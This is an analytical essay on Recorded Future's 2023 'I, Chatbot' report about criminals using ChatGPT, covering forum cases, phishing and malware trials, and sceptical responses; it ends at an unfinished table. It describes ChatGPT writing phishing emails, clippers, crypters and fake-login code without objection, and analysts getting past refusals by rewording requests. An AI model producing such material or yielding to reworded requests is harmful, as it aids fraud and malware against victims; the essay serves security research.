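# Recorded Future's "I, Chatbot" report on ChatGPT and cybercrime

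## How the report came about and how it was made

Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot* is a 23-page report on how criminals were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Insikt Group, Recorded Future's threat research division, published it on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Its main claim is that ChatGPT lowers the barrier to entry to cybercrime for people with little programming or technical skill. The barrier to entry is the skill, money, tools or contacts a person needs to commit a given cybercrime.

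In the security industry, a threat actor is a person or group that carries out or attempts attacks or fraud. Insikt Group thought the least skilled threat actors were the main short-term concern. It named script kiddies first (would-be hackers with little skill who rely on tools made by others), then hacktivists, scammers, spammers and payment card fraudsters. It thought government hackers could also misuse ChatGPT but were a less immediate threat.

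### Recorded Future and its interest in the subject

Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, information about who attacks computer systems, how they do it and which targets they choose. Christopher Ahlberg and Staffan Truvé founded the Boston-based company in 2009. According to CRN's *ChatGPT Is A ‘Powerful’ Tool For Cybercrime*, which covered the report, its product combines continuous data collection with analysis by the company's own researchers. At the time, the company claimed more than 1,500 businesses and government organisations as clients. The company's Insikt Group dates from 2017 and takes its name from the Swedish word for insight. The company says the group's members have backgrounds in government, law enforcement, the military and intelligence agencies. None of them signed *I, Chatbot* by name.

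Recorded Future has a commercial interest in the threats it describes, because the more seriously a security department takes criminal use of ChatGPT, the more reason it has to pay someone to watch criminal forums. That is a reason to be careful with Insikt Group's general statements, but less of a reason to doubt the posts it reproduced. Its analysts dismissed a number of criminals' boasts as exaggeration and some offers as scams, which they would be unlikely to do if the report were purely a sales document.

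The company also became a customer of OpenAI. On 11 April, 75 days after the report, Recorded Future (2023) launched a product to summarise threats for clients, built on an OpenAI model that the company had trained on more than 40,000 of Insikt Group's notes. According to CyberScoop's *Recorded Future offers peek at the AI future of threat intelligence*, the company pays OpenAI based on how much it queries the model. When the payments company Mastercard (2024) agreed to buy Recorded Future for $2.65 billion, it said Recorded Future had more than 1,900 clients, including the governments of 45 countries.

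### ChatGPT's launch and Check Point's three cases

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. The company had trained the chatbot to refuse inappropriate requests and added a separate filter for some kinds of unsafe content. Together, such training and filters are called guardrails. OpenAI (2022) admitted at launch that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, and that the filter would miss some content and wrongly block other content. Two months later, Insikt Group similarly found that ChatGPT flagged or refused openly malicious requests but answered several others whose results a criminal could use.

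Security researchers began to test this almost at once. On 19 December, Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022) of Check Point Research, the research arm of another security company, argued in *OpwnAI* that easier code generation could help less-skilled threat actors launch attacks. The central idea of *I, Chatbot* was therefore published more than a month before the report itself. Check Point did not yet have evidence that criminals had taken up the tool. Check Point Research offered some on 6 January in *OPWNAI* (2023), which described three cases from criminal forums.

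The first concerned an infostealer, a type of malware (malicious software) that collects files, passwords or other data from an infected computer. On 29 December a forum user opened a thread about the benefits of ChatGPT for malware. He said he had been using the chatbot to recreate malicious programs from published research, and he shared a short one that looked for common types of document and sent copies elsewhere. Check Point analysed the code and confirmed that it worked as he claimed, in a basic way. He had posted hacking scripts before, and Check Point thought he was a technically minded person who wanted to show less capable criminals what they could do.

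In the second case, from 21 December, a user named USDoD posted a script for encrypting and decrypting files and stressed that it was the first he had ever written. When another member remarked that the code looked like OpenAI's, he confirmed that the chatbot had helped him finish it. Check Point thought that someone who fixed the script's faults could turn it into ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. USDoD had limited technical skill, and ChatGPT helped him get further. But he was also an active and reputable member of the criminal community who sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies, so he had passed most of the barrier to entry without a chatbot.

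In the third thread, from New Year's Eve, the poster promised scripts for building a dark-web marketplace. The dark web is the part of the internet that people can reach only through anonymising software, and its markets sell things like stolen accounts, payment cards and drugs. The code shown in the thread fetched current cryptocurrency prices from an outside service, which is a small and in itself harmless part of running such a marketplace.

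Check Point called the tools "pretty basic" and thought it too early to say whether ChatGPT would become a favourite among criminals. On 10 January, the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed Check Point's cases in Schneier on Security's *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023). He judged the code not that good but thought it gave script kiddies new capabilities.

Insikt Group reused at least two of Check Point's three cases. It reproduced the infostealer thread, with the same date and nearly the same title, identified the author as "0x27" and the site as BreachForums, and said the thread had sparked researchers' interest in the subject. It also reproduced USDoD's encryption script and showed a BreachForums post by a user named "Pain" with a tutorial on scripts for dark-web marketplaces. This is apparently Check Point's third case, because it has the same subject and the same reliance on outside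 services, though Check Point's text names neither the author nor the forum.

Both reports describe the same two or three forum users, so they are not independent evidence. Insikt Group linked to Check Point's article and added posts from other forums, several of them Russian-language, along with its own trials of the chatbot.

Recorded Future also noticed that publicity had begun to affect the forums. 0x27 and USDoD were trying to raise their standing with other members by pointing to articles about the malicious use of ChatGPT, published by Check Point, Ars Technica and Forbes (*Armed With ChatGPT, Cybercriminals Build Malware And Plot Fake Girl Bots*, 2023). So by January at least some of the people whose posts served as evidence knew that researchers and journalists were reading them, and were benefiting from the attention.

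### Searching, reading and reproducing

Insikt Group wrote no methods section, but its analysts evidently did three kinds of work. They first searched Recorded Future's own collection. According to the company's white paper *The Security Intelligence Graph*, software builds this collection by gathering text from the internet, picking out the names, events and dates in it, and storing what it finds as "references". Each reference records one mention of a subject, with details such as the source and the time of publication. When the white paper appeared, the collection held more than 63 billion references and was typically growing by more than 40 million a day.

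Insikt Group used this collection to chart how often ChatGPT came up on criminal forums and to produce the report's best-known figure, about 1,582 references to threat actors discussing or sharing code from ChatGPT. The figure counts references, not people, attacks or working programs, and a single busy thread can presumably produce many. Insikt Group did not publish its search terms or say whether it had removed duplicates, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

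The analysts then read selected threads and included screenshots of them in the report. Some of the posts contained a proof of concept, which demonstrates that something can be done without using it against a victim. Reading the threads allowed the analysts to compare code with what its author said about it, which a keyword search could not do. For example, one user of the forum Cracked advertised a bot, supposedly written by ChatGPT, that would inflate play counts on the music service SoundCloud, but the analysts found only a rudimentary request to SoundCloud's servers. However, Insikt Group did not explain how it chose the threads, and selected examples can show that something was happening but not how common it was.

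Lastly, the analysts asked ChatGPT to reproduce what the posts showed. It wrote phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful file or giving up information, and several kinds of malicious code similar to what the analysts had seen on the forums. They also gave it ordinary writing and programming jobs of the sort people advertise on the freelancing site Fiverr, because some criminals claimed to be making money by passing off the chatbot's work as their own.

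These trials make it more believable that ChatGPT had produced simple malicious programs for forum users, as some claimed in January 2023. They are weaker evidence about what beginners could do. Insikt Group listed among its key findings that it had managed all this with "limited time and experience on the ChatGPT platform", but its staff already had experience with malware. They knew what to ask for and could tell whether the answer looked right, which a script kiddie may be unable to do. They also did not describe running any of the resulting programs on a test machine.

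### How Insikt Group ranked the forums

*I, Chatbot* ranks most of the forums it mentions by tier. It describes the Russian-language forums Exploit and XSS as top-tier, BreachForums as mid-tier, and the English-language Cracked as low-tier. Insikt Group did not define these tiers, so readers have to work out what they mean from elsewhere.

Recorded Future had publicly sorted forums once before, in *Dark Networks*. The study is undated, but ArnoldIT's *Socially Dark* (2018) discussed it in July 2018. The researchers took about 1,000 threat actors who had accounts on many sites, assuming that the same username meant the same person. They linked users who posted on the same sites, with stronger links for those who shared more sites, and an algorithm then found three clusters. The first consisted of low-tier forums, which were usually free and open and had many novices. The second consisted of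 higher-tier forums, which generally restrict access, for instance by vetting applicants, and whose members are experienced and have a reputation to lose. The third consisted of markets, whose users seldom posted on the forums under the same names.

This scheme has no middle tier. *Understanding Illicit Ecosystems* (2026), by the rival company Flashpoint, supplies criteria for one, though it appeared three years after *I, Chatbot* and its criteria may not match what Insikt Group meant. It ranks forums by how hard they are to join, how skilled their members are, how valuable their goods are and how careful the community is about security. Joining a mid-tier forum in this sense typically requires a small fee, a deposit or a recommendation from an existing member, and the members include both experienced and aspiring criminals. BreachForums roughly fits this description. According to Sophos'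 *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums* (2022), it had existed only since April 2022 and specialised in leaked data, while XSS was long established but less exclusive than Exploit.

The forums' ranks matter to the main claim because talk of ChatGPT on Exploit or XSS suggests that interest extends beyond script kiddies. But the ranks apply to the forums, not to the people who post on them. *Dark Networks* itself found a significant group of people active on both low-tier and higher-tier forums.

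Insikt Group described nearly all its criminal sources as "dark web and special-access", a phrase that should also be read with caution. A special-access forum requires registration, vetting or payment to read, and the term suggests a closed circle of professionals. But Insikt Group used the full phrase for the SoundCloud thread on Cracked, a low-tier forum, and noted that anyone could read many of the money-making tutorials without registering.

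### The passages from ChatGPT

Insikt Group had ChatGPT write the description of itself that opens the background section, and the whole section on mitigations. The report prints both passages word for word, labels them clearly and gives the prompts. Insikt Group explained that it did this partly to demonstrate what the chatbot could do. Check Point's January post had also included ChatGPT's answer to a question about its own abuse, but only as a curiosity at the end.

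The generated background contains errors. It gives 2019 as the year ChatGPT "was first released" and 2020 as the year it received a version 3, but those are the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3, earlier language models from OpenAI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, as Insikt Group's analysts wrote on the first page and again directly after the generated passage. The background also contains the claim that the model cannot answer questions that depend on the context of the conversation. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it presented the ability to answer follow-up questions as a feature and warned that the chatbot sometimes gives plausible-sounding but incorrect answers.

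The passage works fairly well as a demonstration, though perhaps not in the way Insikt Group intended, because the prose is fluent and a newcomer could not spot the error. It fails as background because Insikt Group added no correction. The web edition of Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot* is an excerpt that omits the analysis of phishing and malware but still includes the false date.

The mitigations have little substance, which is a bigger problem than any errors in them. "I, Chatbot" recommends better algorithms for detecting malicious software, more awareness, training in ethical decisions, and cooperation between governments and industry on new rules. It gives no guidance on what a security team should do first or which tools to use. One item makes the circular point that software already known to be malicious is more likely to be flagged as malicious. Much of the rest concerns how to find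 out whether malware came from a GPT model, which a company under attack has little need to know. The mitigations omit phishing, which Insikt Group had put first in its own list of threats.

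## The report's case that ChatGPT helps unskilled criminals

Insikt Group argues that ChatGPT helps people who want to commit a cybercrime but do not know how to begin. They could already search for tutorials, ask questions on a forum or buy a finished tool, but they had to know what to search for, which result suited the job and which sellers were cheats. ChatGPT accepts a request in ordinary language, writes a suitable example and explains it. It can also help when the code fails, and OpenAI's launch announcement includes a sample conversation with a user who cannot get a program to work. Recorded Future described the chatbot as a source of "real-time examples, tutorials, and resources" for threat actors who might not know where to start. It thought an elementary understanding of computer science and security was enough to get effective results.

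Insikt Group acknowledged that the code in its report resembled publicly available code, but thought ChatGPT let people get code for a specific purpose faster. The argument doesn't depend on ChatGPT writing anything new, because a beginner may be unable to find or adapt what is already online. Similarly, a scammer with poor English may struggle to adapt an existing email to a new victim, even though there are plenty of well-written ones to copy.

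Insikt Group ranked script kiddies, scammers and card fraudsters above governments as the near-term threat, but gave few explicit reasons. Its reasoning was probably that government hackers already have programmers and translators, so a tool that writes simple code and clean English adds little. The ranking also fits what the analysts found within days of ChatGPT's launch: "buggy but functional" malware, money-making schemes and tutorials on deceiving people. They thought none of this was as serious as ransomware, data extortion or denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it fails), though they considered all three possible later.

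The ranking may partly reflect where Insikt Group looked. Government hackers have little reason to discuss their methods on criminal forums, so a search of those forums will mostly turn up criminals.

### Phishing

The forum evidence on phishing is thin. A BreachForums user named Suzmoon started a thread asking whether ChatGPT would be useful for phishing. Another user, ToyotaCorolla, suggested that emails written by the chatbot could deliver infostealers or loaders (programs that install other malware). Insikt Group did not reproduce any email that either user had sent to a victim.

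The report's case therefore depends mostly on the analysts' own test. They asked ChatGPT for emails typical of spearphishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person or organisation. One email used urgency and emotion to persuade the reader to download an attached program. Another used the authority of the reader's chief executive to get the reader to click a suspicious link. The analysts found none of the usual warning signs, such as spelling and grammar mistakes, misused vocabulary and confusing wording. Those signs often point to an attacker who is not fluent in English and relies on machine translation.

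Insikt Group expected ChatGPT to help two kinds of criminals with poor English: ransomware affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware that others have developed, and initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell the access. It noted that a phishing email can be the first step in a ransomware attack, but cautioned that phishing alone doesn't indicate that one is coming, because many kinds of threat actors use it.

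The part about emails is probably the most convincing in the report, because the user needs so little skill. ChatGPT's emails read well without correction, which is all they have to do, whereas a beginner may not know how to fix code that doesn't run. But the analysts did not send the emails to test subjects, so they could not say whether more people would fall for them. They also did not compare them with a good template or the output of a translation program. Affiliates and access brokers are not beginners, and ChatGPT removes their language problem without changing the rest of their job. That is a narrower benefit than the report's main claim describes.

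The analysts also got ChatGPT to write code for copying the design of existing websites, which a criminal could use to build a fake login page. It did this even for the sites of banks and payment card operators, without flagging the requests. The report lists payment card fraudsters among the main threats but describes no case of one using ChatGPT.

The report also listed other scams that the chatbot could make easier, including romance scams, sextortion, impersonating customer service staff, and business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Insikt Group said it had found no concrete examples of these on the forums, so they are predictions. They are reasonable, since all these scams depend on persuasive writing.

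### Malware

The malware section has more material from forums. Apart from the BreachForums posts that Check Point Research had already described, the most interesting examples come from the two top-tier forums, XSS and Exploit.

On 6 January, an XSS member named ch38urek posted a tutorial on developing malware with ChatGPT. ch38urek also shared free code for an infostealer. High-profile threat actors responded well to the tutorial, and several people said they had used the code in their own malware. ch38urek said the code was in Python, but the analysts thought it was in PowerShell. This may have been a slip, or ch38urek may not have known much about the code, which would be a small piece of evidence for the report's claim.

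TrafficShop, another XSS member, shared a clipper, which is malware that waits for someone to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the attacker's, so that the attacker receives the payment. After a preliminary analysis, Recorded Future judged that the program did what a clipper normally does. The analysts then asked ChatGPT to write a clipper, and it produced versions in three programming languages without objecting.

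On Exploit, a user named Shrecklefish claimed to have been making money for weeks by having ChatGPT write code for drainers, which empty victims' cryptocurrency wallets. Insikt Group did not confirm the earnings. Another Exploit member, deadadam, opened a thread about using ChatGPT to make a crypter, a program that disguises malware to evade security software. Insikt Group had previously seen deadadam dealing with access brokers linked to ransomware groups.

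Criminals often pay significant per-file fees for crypter services. If a chatbot could provide a working crypter for free, they would need less money as well as less skill to get started. A crypter is useless to a criminal unless it fools antivirus programs. ChatGPT wrote crypters for the analysts, but the analysts did not describe testing them against any antivirus program.

However, Insikt Group thought most antivirus products would probably catch malware built from the code on the forums, because so much of that code resembled public code. It also found that most threads about ChatGPT and malware were speculation, with no proof of concept. It thought the people in those threads were probably non-technical and were trying to get information from more experienced criminals.

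The analysts found several threads like the one about SoundCloud, in which the poster wrongly presented a trivial script as malware. Some of these posters were selling or auctioning their scripts, and Insikt Group believed they meant to cheat script kiddies who could not tell useful code from useless.

This last observation counts against the main claim, because someone who cannot tell whether a purchased script works will have much the same trouble with a script from ChatGPT. A chatbot, unlike a dishonest seller, will keep answering questions and correcting its code, but the user still needs to notice that something is wrong and describe it, and ChatGPT at the time could be confidently wrong about its own answers. The argument depends on how far this back-and-forth makes up for a beginner's ignorance, which Insikt Group did not test.

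### What the 1,582 references show

Insikt Group's malware evidence included approximately 1,582 references to threat actors "discussing and sharing" proof-of-concept code from ChatGPT. Software creates such references automatically, and Insikt Group did not say that anyone had read all of them or examined that many pieces of code.

The report does not make clear what counted as a reference. If each one had to involve actual code, the count must exclude the speculative threads, and 1,582 would be a lot of code for eight weeks. If discussion alone was enough, most of the references may be speculation that Insikt Group itself set aside. The second reading seems more likely, since the analysts said that most threads and posts on the subject contained no proof of concept.

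The report also gives no total to compare this figure with. The figure works out to about 28 references a day across all the criminal sources Recorded Future was watching in the 57 days after ChatGPT's launch. Whether that is a lot depends on how much the users of those sources wrote about other topics. ChatGPT would have been a major topic if the same sources had produced 20,000 references to malware in that time, but a minor one if they had produced two million.

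Recorded Future's daily total of new references cannot fill the gap because it covers everything the company collected, not only criminal forums. It is also old: *The Engine Behind Security Intelligence Explained* (Truvé, 2019) gave the total almost three years before ChatGPT's launch. Insikt Group's chart of ChatGPT mentions shows that interest rose, but not what share of those mentions concerned malware.

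The count suggests that ChatGPT and malware had become a regular topic on criminal forums within two months, but it doesn't show how many of the people involved were beginners.

### The claim that ChatGPT "can be trained"

Insikt Group's list of ways to abuse ChatGPT for malware begins with the claim that it "can be trained" on malicious code from public repositories to produce unique variations that antivirus software does not detect. If this were literally true in January 2023, it would be one of the most serious findings in the report. CRN repeated the claim on the day of publication.

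Training changes the model itself. A developer supplies examples, and a computer adjusts the numbers that make up the model until its answers come closer to the examples. AI companies sometimes let customers do a limited version of this, called fine-tuning, on a model that has already finished its main training.

In January 2023, nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune ChatGPT. Until 1 March, people could use it only through OpenAI's website, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023). That day, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced that developers could access ChatGPT's model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Developers could then build the model into their own products, but not fine-tune it. OpenAI introduced fine-tuning for the model in August, almost seven months after *I, Chatbot*, and said it would screen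 customers' training data for unsafe content.

Users did have two weaker options in January. The first was to fine-tune one of OpenAI's older GPT‑3 models, which paying developers had been able to do since OpenAI published *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* in December 2021. Fewer than 100 examples were enough to see some benefit. But these models were not ChatGPT, and a script kiddie was unlikely to take this route because it required assembling a file of examples and knowing how to use the resulting model.

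The second option was to paste existing code into a conversation and ask for a different version, which leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI distinguishes putting examples in a request from fine-tuning, which can use many more examples than a request can hold. Insikt Group may well have meant pasting code and used "trained" loosely. Or the mistake may have come from ChatGPT, since the background section it wrote for the report twice states that the model "can be fine-tuned".

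Insikt Group also made its claim about antivirus software without describing any test of a variation against an antivirus product, and two pages later it expected most products to catch the code on the forums. It was more careful in its outlook section, where it wrote that criminals could use GPT models to translate code between programming languages and add layers of disguise "in attempts to" avoid detection, without claiming that the attempts would work.

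### Fraud and disinformation

The report gives less space to fraud than to malware, although fraud better fits the idea of a low barrier to entry because many of the schemes need no programming. According to Recorded Future, criminals were taking on freelance jobs and having ChatGPT do the work in bulk. When the analysts tested ChatGPT on Fiverr jobs, it wrote papers of 500 to 1,000 words in seconds, including an essay on the causes of the American Revolution. It also wrote code for a website banner and an email newsletter.

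Other threat actors said they had used ChatGPT to write e-books, which they sold under pen names. Some claimed to make more than $4,000 a day by deceiving clients and customers. Insikt Group called these earnings possible but probably exaggerated to draw visitors to the author's profile. The report contains no sales records or other support for the number, so even calling it possible seems generous.

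Between 16 December and 2 January, users of the forum Cracked also advertised ways to automate bets at online casinos and to earn commissions by sending people to shopping links. Elsewhere, criminals used ChatGPT to write scripts for cheating in online video games.

These schemes show that people with few skills were quick to try ChatGPT, but much of what they did is only loosely cybercrime. A freelancer who passes off a chatbot's essay as original work deceives the client but does much less harm than an infostealer, and a freelancer could use the same tool with the client's consent. Insikt Group uses "threat actor" broadly enough to cover both deceptive freelancers and people who spread infostealers, which makes criminal adoption look more uniform than it was.

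Some people also had trouble getting access to ChatGPT itself. Forum users asked for OpenAI accounts that nobody could trace to them, and an XSS member complained that a Russian phone number did not work for verification. On Zelenka, another Russian-language forum, a user named Labellss offered to generate code with ChatGPT on request. The offer suggests that some would-be customers either could not open an account or did not want to write the prompts themselves.

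Insikt Group's evidence on disinformation came almost entirely from its own trials. ChatGPT wrote fake breaking-news posts, a template for a news agency alert about a celebrity's death, and glowing and damning reviews of a fictitious travel agency. It refused some openly harmful requests but complied after the analysts reworded them. Insikt Group thought criminals, governments and unscrupulous public relations firms could use ChatGPT this way, but it gave no example of a campaign that had. The trials are also weak evidence that ChatGPT helps unskilled criminals, because writing a short false news story never took much skill.

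### From the examples to beginners

Insikt Group showed that ChatGPT could produce things an unskilled criminal would want. To show that it lowers the barrier to entry, the group would also have to show what such a person can do only with the chatbot's help. The analysts' reproductions do not show this, because the analysts already knew what to ask for. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, a study of AI use on cybercrime forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue more generally that experienced researchers' laboratory results are a poor guide to what people in the criminal underground can do in practice.

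Insikt Group also did not compare ChatGPT with the alternatives by giving anyone the same task with a search engine or the ready-made tools that already circulated on forums. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skill offenders got little use out of AI coding tools compared with such pre-made scripts. Script kiddies already rely on other people's tools, so being unable to write their own may not be what holds them back.

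The forum posts are also weak evidence that ChatGPT helps unskilled criminals. Most of the better examples came from members of the forums XSS and Exploit, at least one of whom had contacts close to ransomware groups. Insikt Group's only example of someone who might not have known where to start was USDoD, who was new to programming but already well established as a criminal. Actual beginners appear in the report mainly asking questions or being targeted by scams.

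The people who reused ch38urek's infostealer come closest to the unskilled criminals Insikt Group was worried about, though the report does not give their level of skill. But they were copying a finished script from a forum, as script kiddies had done for years. Any direct help from ChatGPT went to ch38urek, and the copiers only gained one more free script to choose from.

Insikt Group's claim that ChatGPT lowers the barrier to cybercrime could still be true. Saving a beginner even a few evenings of work would be enough. But the report doesn't show whether the reduction is small or large, and a security department would respond quite differently to each.

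Measuring the difference requires an experiment with a control group. The research organisation RAND later ran one for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI tools, and the researchers compared the tools' effect at different skill levels.

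## How the press, officials and other researchers read the forum evidence

Nobody had run an experiment like RAND's in early 2023, so journalists and officials had to judge ChatGPT's value to criminals from forum posts and security companies' accounts of them. Few appear to have written about *I, Chatbot* itself. CRN covered it on the day of publication, and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency cited it two weeks later. Red Sky Alliance reposted most of the executive summary in its *ChatGPT Review* and thanked Recorded Future, but added no assessment. Other commentators mostly responded to Check Point Research's three cases or to criminal chatbots in general.

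### Press coverage

CRN led with the lowered barrier to entry and, in its headline, called ChatGPT a "powerful" tool for cybercrime. Insikt Group was more cautious, writing that ChatGPT's imitation of human language gives it the potential to be a powerful tool for phishing and social engineering (manipulating people). CRN quoted that sentence later in the article.

CRN also gave the figure of 1,582 references and said they included conversations in which criminals shared code that could be turned into malware. It included the report's caveat that most antivirus products would probably catch the code, but left out the next paragraph, in which Insikt Group says that most threads were speculation. It also repeated the claim about training ChatGPT without questioning it. A reader could easily have thought that more than a thousand criminals were trading working malware.

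The only outsider CRN quoted was Russell Reeder, who ran the IT company Netrix Global. He thought someone needed to police the technology, but he also thought OpenAI was doing its best and that a layman could not get malware simply by asking ChatGPT for it. His view fits poorly with the article's opening, and CRN did not try to reconcile the two.

Bruce Schneier commented on his blog, Schneier on Security, 16 days before "I, Chatbot" was published, so he was responding only to Check Point's findings. He wrote that ChatGPT-written malware was "in the wild", a phrase the security industry normally uses for malware that is attacking real victims. Check Point had found forum posts but no victims. Schneier added that he did not know how significant such malware would become.

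Some of his readers were more sceptical. Stéphane Bortzmeyer replied that ChatGPT makes big mistakes that only an expert can spot, and suspected Check Point of seeking publicity. Another reader pointed out that would-be hackers already had mature, ready-made tools, so they had little reason to bother with a chatbot. These are only blog comments, but Hughes and colleagues later found support on the forums for the point about existing tools.

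Specialists mostly agreed that the code was poor. Flashpoint's *The AI Risk Landscape* (2023) described the code seen by March as very basic or full of bugs. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told TechTarget that his team had not seen ChatGPT create anything really sophisticated. He was more concerned about new people starting to develop criminal tools.

The disagreement was mainly about whether poor code matters when more people can produce it. That depends on whether the code runs, since a script kiddie probably could not fix code that doesn't. MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023) argued that ChatGPT struggled to write functional code, and that even the sample in an article about supposedly self-changing malware did not work.

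### Singapore's Cyber Security Agency

The agency, known as CSA, discussed ChatGPT in the 10 February issue of its monthly bulletin, which draws on published articles and commentaries. CSA (2023) said that Check Point and Recorded Future had noticed criminals promoting programs written by ChatGPT. Its two examples were a program that steals common file types and a script that generates cryptographic keys. These closely match the BreachForums posts by 0x27 and USDoD that appear in both companies' reports, so citing two companies makes the evidence look broader than it was.

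CSA noted that the companies considered the programs fairly basic. It called ChatGPT's ability to write malware "mostly an extended proof-of-concept" for the time being. Using such a program in a real attack would take more expertise than most novices have, and sophisticated hackers would probably already have better tools.

Even so, CSA thought novices had the most to gain. It expected them to use ChatGPT mainly to learn, by having it recommend tools, explain how to use them and find mistakes in their code. It thought this could lead to more attempts to scout and break into computer systems. It is more plausible that ChatGPT lowers the barrier to cybercrime by teaching beginners than by supplying them with finished malware, but CSA offered no cases of novices who had learned this way.

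The bulletin also rated the threat from each use of ChatGPT at each stage of an attack, on a scale of up to five stars. It gave phishing three stars for helping an attacker get into a system, and writing malicious code two stars for each of the later stages. CSA did not mean the scale very seriously. ChatGPT had generated it, and it ran from the harmless film robot Wall-E to Skynet, the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films. But rating phishing above malicious code matches the strength of the evidence in *I, Chatbot*.

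CSA also said that a hacker who gets help from ChatGPT no longer needs to ask for it on a forum. If that is right, the beginners who benefit most may be the least likely to post, and researchers who read forums would miss them.

### How publicity affected the forums

Insikt Group thought press coverage might be giving some legitimacy to 0x27 and USDoD, who were using articles about themselves to gain credibility. It also thought media attention motivates some criminals as much as money does.

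*ChatGPT's dark side* (2023), by Cybersixgill, another threat-intelligence company, supports this. Check Point and Forbes published their articles on 6 January. The next day, the person who started the 29 December infostealer thread shared several news articles that mentioned his activities, posted an update to the infostealer, and promised future threads about hiding malware from security software. Cybersixgill did not name him, but the date and the program match 0x27's thread.

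When journalists are looking for malware written by ChatGPT, forum users have a reason to exaggerate. A user can attract attention by crediting the chatbot with code he wrote himself or copied from elsewhere. Analysts can check what the code does, as Insikt Group did with several programs, but they usually cannot tell from the code alone who or what wrote it.

Posts from before the coverage are therefore somewhat better evidence. USDoD admitted in December, and only when prompted, that the chatbot had helped him. The admission made his first script look less impressive, so he had little reason to make it up. ch38urek's tutorial on XSS dates from 6 January, the day the articles appeared, so it is harder to know what motivated it.

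Publicity may also have inflated Recorded Future's count. A search for ChatGPT and malware could pick up a forum post that links to an article about them, along with the replies, even if nobody in the thread had used the chatbot.

Attention can also drive people away from a tool. The developers of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals from June 2023, closed it in August and named media coverage as a key reason. One XSS user thought it best to avoid WormGPT because it had become so well known. Forum posts can therefore overstate criminals' use of AI when users want attention, or understate it when users want to avoid being noticed.

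### Sophos and the sceptical reading

The most detailed case from 2023 against the alarm over chatbots and cybercrime is *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a study by Sophos X-Ops, the research team of the security company Sophos. The study responded to coverage of WormGPT and a similar product called FraudGPT. It did not mention Recorded Future, but its findings bear on the main claim of *I, Chatbot*.

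The researchers read discussions on Exploit, XSS, Breach Forums and Hackforums to see how people used chatbots such as ChatGPT and what they thought of them. Insikt Group also used three of these forums as sources, although the first version of Breach Forums had shut down in 2023 and the researchers read the second. Hackforums is an older English-language forum with a reputation for attracting script kiddies. The researchers conducted no surveys or interviews. They called the work exploratory and cautioned that the opinions they found did not represent all threat actors.

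Sophos found that AI was not a popular subject on the forums. Two of them had fewer than 100 posts about it, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Many of the AI posts were about getting around guardrails or selling stolen ChatGPT accounts. The researchers found only a few examples of malware or attack tools made with AI, all proofs of concept. None of the malware they saw on Breach Forums and Hackforums was novel or sophisticated.

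Many forum users were unimpressed. One Exploit member called ChatGPT "completely useless" for completing malware code, and a Hackforums member said people could just use Google. Others worried that security software might detect AI-written code more easily, that Microsoft might use their requests to improve its antivirus products, or that the police might be able to read those requests.

The script kiddies in the study wanted ChatGPT to write malware they could not write themselves, but often could not get past its refusals or understand the errors in its code. One Breach Forums user asked how to use ChatGPT to hack anyone. A Hackforums user whose requests had failed decided to start with a script that only recorded an internet address in a text file. The administrator of XSS set up a bot that used one of OpenAI's models to answer members' technical questions, but it refused when a member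 asked how to code malware.

Another XSS member said ChatGPT had helped him turn an idea for spreading malware into a proof of concept, a website that would offer visitors an altered version of their selfie with malware inside. He then posted screenshots that showed his full name and what appeared to be his own face. ChatGPT may have made the programming easier, but he still lacked the basic caution needed to avoid arrest.

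This is better evidence about beginners than anything in *I, Chatbot*, because Sophos observed unskilled people trying to use the tool. But it is biased towards people who get stuck, because they ask for help in public while those who succeed may say nothing, as CSA's point about discreet help implies. Sophos found little evidence of criminals admitting to using AI in real attacks, but accepted that such attacks could be happening anyway. One Hackforums user claimed to have made a keylogger (a program that records what a victim types) that no antivirus product on the checking service VirusTotal had detected.

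Sophos and Insikt Group agreed on much. Both found a lot of simple code, and more talk than working malware. Both found forum users committing or suspecting fraud around AI products. Insikt Group found trivial scripts offered for sale as malware, and Sophos found users who called WormGPT a scam. They both considered deceptive writing one of the more realistic dangers.

Insikt Group and Sophos differed on the top-tier forums, XSS and Exploit. Insikt Group's better malware examples came from these forums, but Sophos saw little sign of members trying to generate malware there. Sophos found that they mostly discussed future possibilities, while users of the two lower-end forums experimented more. Skilled criminals may have tried ChatGPT in its first weeks and lost interest, or Insikt Group may have picked out the few notable posts, which would look rare to someone reading the forums more broadly.

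Other companies reached similarly restrained conclusions. In *Hype vs. Reality*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded that generative AI had not disrupted the criminal underground the way it had other industries. Sophos, which learned of their work while writing its own, said the two agreed in some areas. In its review of 2023, Recorded Future (2024) wrote that full-scale uses of generative AI still seemed several years away, despite the early hype about ChatGPT. *I, Chatbot* had raised government disinformation only as a possibility, but the review confirmed that governments were already using AI-generated images in influence operations and gave a China-linked group as an example.

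More recent research also suggests that talk about AI is a poor measure of its use in crime. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, divides fraud into six stages. AI had become a routine topic in discussions of capabilities, but the stages of carrying out a fraud and extracting the proceeds together contained only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000.

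### Comparing the counts

In another widely reported count, the security company Kaspersky (2024) found nearly 3,000 dark-web posts in 2023 about using ChatGPT and similar models for illegal activities. This figure is not directly comparable with the other two counts because they measure different things.

| Company | What it counted | Period | Where it looked |
|---|---|---|---|
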